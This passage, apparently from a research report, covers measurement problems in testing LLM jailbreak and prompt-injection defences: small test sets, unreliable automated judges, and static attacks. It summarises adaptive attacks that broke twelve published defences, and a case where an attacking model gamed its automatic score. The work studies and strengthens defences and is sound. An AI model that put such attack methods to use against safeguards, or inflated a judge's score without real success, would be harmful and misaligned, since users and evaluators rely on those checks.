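Pairing may help tests of defences less than these figures suggest. Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, where models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions. A filter and a safety-trained model work in different ways and could fail on different requests. If they do, pairing would do little to reduce random error.

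Averaging over $K$ responses per request divides the variance from the model's random choice of words by $K$, but leaves the variance from the choice of requests unchanged. The spread between repeated runs of one test is therefore a poor error bar, although some researchers report it. Under greedy decoding, the runs would agree almost perfectly, yet another 100 requests could still produce a different rate.

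In a well-known 2024 claim from OpenAI, Guan and colleagues reported that the company's o1 model resisted more jailbreaks than existing models while refusing fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from the published chart and tested whether the differences between o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were statistically significant.

| Public test set | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
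|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT: harmful requests resisted | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest: harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

The difference on harmful requests is significant by this test, but the difference on harmless ones is not, so the public data can't establish an improvement on both. Beyer and colleagues still consider the original conclusion well supported, because OpenAI also used larger internal test sets, which outsiders can't access.

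However, the re-analysis treats the two models as if they had answered different requests. On these estimates, o1 refused 18 harmless requests and Claude refused 28. If at least 13 of o1's 18 were also among Claude's 28, an exact paired test would give a p-value below 0.05 and the claim would hold on public data. Outside researchers can't run this test because the chart shows only totals. Developers could solve the problem by publishing the result for each request.

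### When no attack succeeds

A perfect score is easy to over-read. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ independent attacks is again $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the true rate. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$:

$$p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A defence that stops all 100 attacks in a test could therefore still let through 3% of them in use. (This limit puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 3.6%.)

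Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to the public test sets. If none of AdvBench's 520 requests succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, a test with all 520 requests would record no success 59% of the time, and a test with StrongREJECT's 313 requests would do so 73% of the time. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence requires 2,995 independent requests without a success.

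Kaur also asks how strongly a clean result favours one defence over another with twice the failure rate. With 520 requests, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. Public test sets can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. At rates below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 requests without a success would not make the better defence twice as credible. Kaur concludes that at such rates developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger test sets.

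One alternative is to use an attack that better distinguishes good defences from poor ones. Suppose, using Kaur's illustrative numbers, that a skilled team breaks poor defences 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. A single failed attempt by this team is nine times as likely against a good defence as against a poor one. The two percentages are hard to measure because evaluators need defences they already know to be good or poor.

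### Repeated responses and related requests

Suppose a team collects ten responses to each of 50 requests and finds nothing harmful among the 500. If it treats the responses as 500 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.6%. If it treats only the 50 requests as independent, the limit is about 5.8%.

The two limits support different claims. The team can say that the average probability of a harmful response across these 50 requests is below 0.6%. For new requests of the same kind, it should say instead that fewer than 5.8% would produce a harmful response in ten tries. Drawing more responses per request can't substitute for testing more requests. If 5% of all such requests always produced a harmful response, a random set of 50 would contain none of them about 8% of the time, and the team would then see a perfect score whether it drew ten responses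 per request or 1,000.

Between these extremes, statisticians use an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per request and $\rho$ is the correlation between responses to the same request. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 500 responses carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

Kaur finds an ambiguity in the safety document for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a response that a scoring model rated worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were rated worse, so a reader can't calculate how often a user would receive such a response.

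Similar requests cause the same problem as repeated responses, because a defence that stops one paraphrase will probably stop the next. Miller measured the effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error tripled when he accounted for questions that share a passage. The 629 security cases in AgentDojo also share only 27 attacker goals. For an attack success rate of 8%, the formula for independent cases gives a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If success depended only on the attacker's goal, it would be about 5 percentage points.

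A human attacker's attempts are also related. An expert who tries 100 wordings, basing each on the response to the last, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second independent trial would need a fresh start, for example with another expert who has not seen the first one's results.

### Using part of a test set

Researchers often test only some of the requests in a public set because strong attacks take a lot of computing time. They may also want to focus on harder examples or leave out poor ones. Beyer and colleagues find that many papers describe the selection badly or not at all.

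Even when teams select test requests at random, their published attack success rates are hard to compare. If an attack succeeds on 30% of the 400 text requests in HarmBench, and two teams each draw 50 of them at random, their measured rates can be 17 points apart even if nothing else differs. The same defence could therefore look much better in one team's test than in the other's. When a team selects requests deliberately, readers can't tell how much of a low rate comes from that selection, or check whether the developers trained the defence on some of the requests in the test.

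Small tests may save less work than they appear to, because a later team that wants a fair comparison has to rerun every earlier defence on its own selection. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new test set come with a small, fixed subset for quick experiments, and that researchers use the full set for their main claims. They warn that reviewers may start to accept results from the subset as sufficient.

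### When a small test is enough

A small test can reliably detect a large effect. The invented filter lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 12% on 100 requests, a drop of 46 points with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. Those 100 requests are enough to conclude that the filter works against this attack. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing opposing views, citing a study that convincingly showed very high success rates for adaptive attacks with only 50 requests. Small tests also let academic groups with little computing power try more ideas.

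The argument weakens as defences improve. The following table shows roughly how many requests per defence are needed to detect a halving of the attack success rate with 80% power, if the two defences are tested on different requests.

| True rates | Requests per defence |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 80 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 |

A set of 100 requests was large enough when new defences lowered the rate from 40% to 20%. For the last row, Kaur estimates a power of 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench's 400 text requests, even with a slightly more lenient significance test. A developer who halves an already low rate will usually get an inconclusive result from either set.

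Beyer and colleagues cite work by Polo and colleagues, who found that 100 well-chosen questions could closely reproduce models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions. Such selection depends on regular patterns in how earlier models answered. But Wang warns that a small number of questions can't give a reliable signal, however they are chosen, when a model's responses vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

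A new defence or attack can also change which requests are hard, so a subset that represents the full set well for safety-trained models may represent it badly for a filter that reacts to particular words. To check, the team would have to run the full set at least once for each new type of defence. If a defence fails on only one request in 1,000, a subset of 100 will probably miss that request unless somebody already knows where the failure is.

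## Errors made by automated judges

Larger tests reduce random error, but they can't correct for a judge that mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones, or the reverse. A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and the harmful responses it misses are false negatives. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful.

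### How judge errors enter the reported rate

Suppose each request gets one response, and let $a$ be the true attack success rate. Harmful responses make up a share $a$ of the total, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. It also flags a fraction FPR of the remaining $1-a$. On average it therefore reports

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR}\times a + \text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Differences in the judge's error rates can reverse a ranking, as with these two invented defences.

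| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 2% | 10% |
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 80% |
| Judge's FPR | 10% | 1% |
| Correctly flagged, as a share of all responses | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all responses | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| Reported attack success rate | 11.6% | 8.9% |

Defence A lets through a fifth as many attacks as B but gets the worse score.

If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both defences, the reported gap would equal the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The gap would look smaller, but the defences would stay in the same order as long as the TPR was higher than the FPR. Equal overall accuracy does not guarantee this. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each, yet reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of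 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

They also cite a real case, in which Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful response, an error that was rare on other models.

Even a judge with constant error rates can understate how much a defence helps. Suppose a judge detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. If a filter lowers the true attack success rate from 58% to 1%, the measured rate falls from about 45% to 2.7%. The first figure is too low because the judge misses some successful attacks, while false positives make up most of the second. The filter cut successful attacks by a factor of 58, but the measured factor is about 16.

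### Correcting the reported rate

Anyone who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Applying this correction to the table recovers 2% and 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

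Researchers have to estimate the error rates from human-labelled responses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a TPR above the FPR, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, a one-point error in the reported rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore pairs the correction with a confidence interval and a method for choosing the labelled responses to narrow that interval.

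Estimating a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model works only if those rates are the same for all the models, and in that case the ranking needs no correction.

The labelled responses also have to resemble the ones in the test. Suppose a team has people label only responses that are hard to judge, and finds that the judge has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% on them. If the judge then flags 15% of the responses in the full test, the correction gives an impossible true rate of −30%. The judge evidently has a lower false positive rate on ordinary responses than on the hard ones.

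Judges that flag too many responses as unsafe also affect large benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models and reported unsafe responses to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests rewritten as jailbreaks. They also found that language-model judges tended to classify safe responses as unsafe, which would tend to raise both figures. Three of the models appeared safer under attack than without one, and Maple and colleagues list the judges' behaviour as one possible reason.

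A reported rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for agents that handle customer transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If such a judge flagged none of 100 responses, and its TPR on individual responses were known to be 20%, the upper limit of about 3% from the previous section would rise to about 15%. But *Catching One in Five* gives the detection rate only for kinds of fault, not for individual responses, and concludes that a zero from this judge sets no limit on the true rate.

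### False positives over many attempts

In a best-of-K test, the judge gets K chances to make a mistake on each request. If its FPR is 1% and its errors are independent, the probability that 100 harmless responses produce at least one "success" is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request. With that many attempts, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear broken on most requests if the judge mislabelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful.

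A judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent across attempts. If the judge misread every response to one request in 100 and made no other mistakes, the false success rate would stay at 1% however many attempts the attacker made. Most judges probably fall between this case and full independence. Beyer and colleagues conclude that results are more likely to be overstated for attacks that make many attempts, and recommend that people read the flagged responses, especially for these attacks.

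### From refusal phrases to scoring guides

The earliest automatic judges looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted every response without one as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) calls this a weak proxy. This method counts useless answers as successes, the problem that led Souly and colleagues to build the StrongREJECT judge in 2024. It also misses harmful answers that begin with an apology.

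Despite earlier criticism, phrase matching was still the most common method in the 37 jailbreak studies published since 2022 that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *GuidedBench*. They also found it the most error-prone. (This is a different Huang from the one who studied decoding settings.) They propose a scoring guide for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the points a useful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, so that the judge only has to check whether each point is present. Reported success rates for some attacks exceeded 90% on earlier benchmarks, but the best of the ten attacks in the new test reached only about 30%.

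Some of the fall has causes other than judge error. The questions were new, and the researchers kept only those that the models refused when asked directly. The score also gives partial credit, so an answer with half of the required points counts as half a success, where an older judge might have counted a whole one. The guides did reduce the variance between three different judge models by at least 76%.

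Judges that assess meaning can still be influenced by features unrelated to harm, such as style. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same data. When the responses were altered to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful response as safe. A defence that changes how a model writes could therefore improve its score without making the answers less harmful.

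*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of harm that differed from the one they already had. Developers with unusually strict or permissive policies therefore can't rely on simply giving the judge their own definition.

### When judges disagree

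Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT's scores, on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks against 25 models. The StrongREJECT judge gave lower success rates throughout, as expected from its stricter definition of success.

The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models, and it differed even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. This variation can change how defences rank, whereas a constant gap would leave their order the same and do little harm. The gaps were probably larger because a request counted as a success if any of the many responses to it was flagged. Without human labels, the comparison can't establish which judge was closer to the truth in any given case.

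o1's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT, which had a p-value of 0.004, came from an automated judge. OpenAI also had people check the responses, and by their count o1 resisted 92% of the harmful requests and Claude 90%. Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.38 for this difference, so o1's apparent advantage largely disappears. If the judge missed no successful attacks, about 35 of the 66 it recorded against Claude were false positives, compared with about 14 of the 39 against o1.

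Mu compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. JADES, which splits a harmful question into smaller ones and scores the response on each, was the most accurate on both sets. On the first set, of 400 responses, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT's method agreed 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. On the second set, of 330 responses with no refusals, JADES agreed 95.2% of the time and had a false positive rate of 3.9%.

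The first set comes from the JADES paper and the second from the paper on JailMeter, another of the six evaluators. Each set may therefore reflect its own paper's idea of a successful jailbreak, although JADES also performed best on the JailMeter set.

Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge detects jailbreaks. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called everything harmless would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test set, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were false positives.

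### Judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. StrongREJECT's small trained judge screened the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged, on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance. Partial compliance was enough to count as harmful, even if the information was wrong. Under this fairly generous definition, only 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper gives these counts but attaches the percentages the wrong way round, so that 78% appear to be harmful.)

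The researchers then tested four other judges on a smaller sample of 2,746 labelled responses. Half the responses for each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges did only slightly better on average. The accuracy of HarmBench's classifier was as low as 45% on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and reached 58% on plain requests to the larger Gemma 27B.

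For responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, where chance would give 50%. Its poor performance therefore can't be explained by its being too strict or too lenient, which moving its threshold would help correct.

These errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, the best-of-N attack, which sends many randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate. The researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful, and best-of-N fell from first place to last. That correction is rough, because a request may have several flagged responses and the attack succeeds if any one is really harmful. With a precision of 22% and five independent flags, at least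 one would be harmful 71% of the time. The correction also leaves out any harmful responses that the judge missed. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that best-of-N belonged in first place.

The accuracy figures behind the claim that judges perform like a coin flip come from a difficult selection of responses and can't be applied to all responses. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that make up most of the output in such a test and that judges classify easily. The harmless responses in the sample had all been misclassified by that judge, and were probably the ones another judge was most likely to misclassify too. Balancing the sample then raised the share of harmful responses from 22% to 50%.

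A judge can have high accuracy across all responses and still be nearly useless for deciding which apparent jailbreaks are real. Suppose a first judge flags 500 of 10,000 responses. Of those 500, 110 are harmful, and the 9,500 it didn't flag are all refusals. A second judge recognises every refusal but guesses at random on the 500. It flags 250 of them, of which 55 are harmful and 195 are harmless. Its overall accuracy is 97.5%, and its false positive rate is only 2% because there are 9,890 harmless responses in total. But 78% of the jailbreaks it reports are false.

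### A judge that misses real successes

A judge can also err mainly by missing harmful responses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built such a judge for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. The judge flags a response only if separate checks find that it complies with the request, stays relevant to the attacker's goal and contains at least half of the harmful elements on a list written for that request. Its verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a false negative rate of 23.6%.

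Requiring all three checks keeps false positives rare but causes the judge to miss more successful jailbreaks. It missed a third of those in biology and 11% of those in cybersecurity, so comparing the two areas would make models look safer on biology than they are.

The final error rates are somewhat lower than the initial 2.9% and 28.5%. Timm and colleagues had people review the 84 responses where the judge and the human label disagreed, without showing them the earlier verdicts. This review changed 18 human labels to match the judge's. Nobody reviewed the responses where judge and human had agreed, although both could have been wrong, so the procedure could only lower the measured error rates.

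How the responses were chosen matters more. For two of the models, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sample contained about as many flagged as unflagged responses. People found real jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 unflagged responses, or 28%. In a full test, the judge may flag far fewer than half of the responses. If it flagged 20%, and the unflagged responses were like those in the sample, it would miss about 54% of the real successes instead of 23.6%. The FPR would fall to about 1%. Researchers therefore have to adjust such error rates for how the sample was drawn before using them in the correction formula.

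The other 200 responses came from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. None of them counted as a real jailbreak after the second look, so they can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss a successful attack on a strong defence.

### Biases tied to particular defences

An automated judge's errors can favour some defences and count against others. A filter that resembles the judge tends to score too well. In the extreme case, where the same model is both filter and judge, the filter blocks every response that the judge would flag. The reported rate of harmful responses is then zero, but any harmful responses that the model misses still get through.

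Suppose a chatbot without a filter would give 200 harmful responses to 1,000 attacks. Filter X blocks 160 of them and filter Y blocks 180, so the true rates of harmful responses are 4% with X and 2% with Y. If the judge is a copy of X, it misses all 40 harmful responses that X lets through, and the measured rate for X is 0%. If the judge detects 80% of the 20 that Y lets through, the measured rate for Y is 1.6%, leaving aside false positives. X then appears to be the better filter, although it lets through twice as many harmful responses as Y.

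This overlap is plausible because developers use the same kind of model as both filter and judge. Llama Guard, for example, began as a safeguard for inputs and outputs, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a later version as a judge. The size of the bias is uncertain, and the best evidence for it is indirect. When three judges in that study all misclassified a response, the remaining judge's accuracy fell sharply, in one case from 54% to 17%. If the judges' errors were independent, it would have stayed at about 54%. Models trained for similar tasks evidently make some of the same errors, so a filter and a judge could too.

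Results can also favour the attacker when the attack and the evaluation use the same judge model. Some attacks keep revising a request until a judge model counts the result as a success. If the same model gives the final verdict, the revisions may have exploited its false positives. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends separate models for the two roles where possible, and acknowledges that its own experiments used the same model in both roles for two of the attacks.

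Automated judges can misclassify the garbled text that some defences produce. Circuit breakers, a form of safety training, make a model produce unintelligible output when it is about to generate harmful material. The attacker gets nothing useful, so the defence has worked, but the judge has to classify text that resembles neither the refusals nor the harmful answers it learned from. Beyer and colleagues cite a finding by Hughes and colleagues that judges have a higher false positive rate (harmless output labelled as harmful) on models with circuit breakers than on comparable models without them.

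Repeated attempts would make the disadvantage much worse. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge's false positive rate is 2% on garbled text and 0.2% on ordinary refusals, and that its errors are independent. With 50 harmless responses per request, it would wrongly record a successful attack on about 64% of requests when the responses are garbled and 10% when they are refusals. A team comparing the two defences might abandon circuit breakers even though neither defence had let any harmful responses through. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test defences of this kind, but it suggests that garbled output may make judges even less reliable.

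Any defence that changes the form of a model's responses can change the judge's error rates. Garbled text is the clearest example, but some models also give deliberately false answers that only sound harmful.

### Checks that improve the estimate

The most direct remedy is for people to read some of the responses from each defence being tested. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking at least a small sample, such as 100 responses, for every new attack or defence. They acknowledge that automated judges are the only practical option at scale. A check of this size would add little to the cost of most studies.

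Which responses people read makes a large difference. A random 100 from a strong defence may include only one or two harmful ones, which is too few to estimate what the judge misses. A team can instead sample the flagged and the cleared responses separately. If the judge flags a share $r$ of all responses, and people find that a share $q$ of the flagged ones and a share $m$ of the cleared ones are harmful, the true rate is approximately

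$$a = r\,q + (1-r)\,m.$$

In the first example in this report, the judge flagged 12% of the responses, and an expert found that a third of those were harmful. If $m$, the share of cleared responses that are harmful, were 1%, the true rate would be about 4.9%. This method does not assume that the judge makes the same errors on other defences. It is most vulnerable to errors in $m$, because even a small one applies to the 88% of responses that the judge cleared. If people read 100 cleared responses and find none harmful, $m$ could still be 3%.

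It also helps to collect several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends, because a single flag is weak evidence when most flags are false. The benefit depends on the judge making different mistakes on different responses. If it consistently misjudges one kind of answer, ten flags may be no better than one, so a person should read at least a few of the flagged responses.

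Adding more judges is less useful than it seems, because they can agree on a wrong verdict. Disagreement between judges is a helpful warning, and Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found several requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong, and averaging their scores did not produce a clear relationship with the human ratings. The close agreement between judges in *GuidedBench* likewise shows that the method is consistent, but not that it is correct.

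Matching totals are even weaker evidence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a judge and a set of human labels can give the same attack success rate while disagreeing about individual responses. If each flags ten responses out of 100, they may have flagged entirely different ones. It also warns that validating a judge with one underlying model does not automatically validate it with another. Mu's figure for StrongREJECT, for instance, comes from running StrongREJECT's scoring instructions on a newer model, so it is little evidence about the small trained judge that flagged the responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

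Researchers could also restrict tests to requests that are easy to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept the 41 of its 100 requests that judges assessed most reliably, but this raised the judges' average accuracy to only 70%. A defence's score on those 41 requests also may not represent its performance on the rest.

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to report a judge's error rates separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack. Readers could not have detected the reversed ranking of defences A and B from a single accuracy figure, but they could correct it using separate TPRs and FPRs. Researchers should also explain how they chose the labelled responses and give the number in each group. The FPR in Timm and colleagues' study, for example, is based on 8 errors in 354 harmless responses and has a 95% confidence interval from 1.1% to 4.4%. With a TPR of 76.4%, a reported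 attack success rate of 5% could then correspond to a true rate from about 0.8% to 5.2%.

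## Defences tested only against weak or familiar attacks

If a team tested its defence against one attack, using a large test set and a perfect judge, it would learn exactly how often that attack succeeds, but not how often other attacks would.

### What a failed attack proves

When an attack fails, the test shows that this attack failed. Calling a defence robust is a claim about every attack that the threat model allows. Let $s(i,a)$ equal 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$, and 0 otherwise. A test of $n$ requests with a static attack $a_0$ measures the quantity on the left, while robustness depends on the one on the right:

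$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(i,a_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(i,a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define the robustness of image classifiers with a similar maximum and explain why it is hard to estimate. A few hundred random examples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling is a poor way to find a worst case. In their example, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary searches for one deliberately.

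As Kaur's example of the skilled team implied, a failed attack is reassuring only if it would probably have broken a weak defence. Suppose half of all new defences are weak and the other half are strong enough to resist every attack. If a static attack that breaks one in ten weak defences fails against a new defence, the probability that the defence is strong rises only from 50% to about 53%. If the attack could break nine in ten weak defences, its failure would raise that probability to about 91%.

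Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to break it. Running the best existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues also follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography that the defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system.

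They also set a limit on attackers, who can refute a defence's claim only with the kind of attack it claims to resist. Success with another kind may still be important to anyone who uses the defence.

### The precedent from image classifiers

This advice came from years of disappointing attempts to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most papers proposing a defence were "quickly shown to be incorrect", and cited 17 papers that had found faults in such defences. One of these, from 2017, showed how to bypass ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

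Many standard attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. The attacker's program changes the image in the direction most likely to cause an error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defence can stop this process by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking.

Masking the gradient need not make a classifier any safer. Suppose a classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and labels it "cat" if the score is above 0.5. A defender then rounds the score to 0 or 1 before releasing it. Nearly every small change to an image leaves the rounded score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's program cannot use it to choose how to alter the image. The measured attack success rate might fall from 95% to 0%, but the classifier still gives every image the same label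 as before, so the images that fooled it still fool it.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can get around it. According to Carlini and colleagues, Papernot and colleagues recovered the missing information by querying the classifier, and Athalye and colleagues did so by changing the quantity that the attack optimises.

Defences for language models are harder to test convincingly than defences for image classifiers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that automatic attacks on image classifiers needed little computation and worked more reliably than any human attacker, so a researcher could run a strong test with little code. Automatic attacks on language models are slower and less dependable, and skilled human attackers regularly outperform them. Many researchers have responded by reusing old attack prompts or running a standard automatic attack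 with limited computation. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language model defences worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

To find out how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markings to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective text that a computer has optimised against known jailbreaks.
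- Training defences teach the model with examples of attacks. The study covered circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- The filters were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. Data Sentinel checks whether suspect material stops a model from repeating a secret key, and MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a second run that lacks the user's request.

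The researchers used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly tries an input, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. One follows gradients, another trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and a third has a language model revise the most promising earlier attempts. The fourth relies on human attackers, for which the researchers held a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

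The researchers chose the attacks they expected to work against each defence rather than running every attack against all of them. They used the gradient method only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They tested eight prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo tasks, using both human competitors and the search method that revises its attacks. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

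| Defence | Type | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

(The figures for PIGuard and MELON are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded against circuit breakers in 100% of cases. Automated judges are prone to false positives on this defence, but Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand. Manual checks were warranted because, in an experiment with StruQ, the attacking model had learned to raise its automatic score in a way that revealed nothing about the defence.

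Nasr and colleagues warn that the success rates may not be comparable across defences. They kept each defence's original benchmark where they could, so "success" means producing dangerous instructions in one test and printing a certain word in another. They wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, with little regard for how much computing that took.

### What people found that the search did not

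The competition and the automatic search shared 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. In every scenario, at least one human competitor succeeded.

This comparison favours the people because it compares the combined results of up to several hundred competitors with a single run of the search, and Nasr and colleagues say that results varied a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. An automatic attack may therefore be roughly as good as one capable person. But if many people can attack a system and share what works, their collective result matters more to a defender.

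The competition also shows how the method of counting can change a verdict. In one scenario, 11.1% of the injections that people submitted against an agent running on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON therefore cut the success rate per submission by a factor of about 28, but it failed when judged by whether anyone succeeded.

Submission rates can also make a defence look worse than it is. When PromptGuard protected the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. This does not show that the filter helped the attackers, because competitors differed in skill and effort, and some may have submitted the same text many times.

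### How far the static tests went wrong

The detailed AgentDojo results allow a comparison of static and adaptive attack success rates on the same model. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which the search found a successful injection within 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
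|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

On Gemini, even the static test cast doubt on Spotlighting, since the attack succeeded 28% of the time with the defence and 30% without it. The 1% figure comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. A reader who saw only the 1% figure might credit Spotlighting with protection that came mostly from the model.

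The static test could not show whether any defence worked on GPT-5 Mini, because the template never succeeded against that model even without a defence. A filter that did nothing would also have had an attack success rate of 0%. A team can easily prevent this mistake by running its attack without the defence and choosing a stronger attack if the success rate is close to zero.

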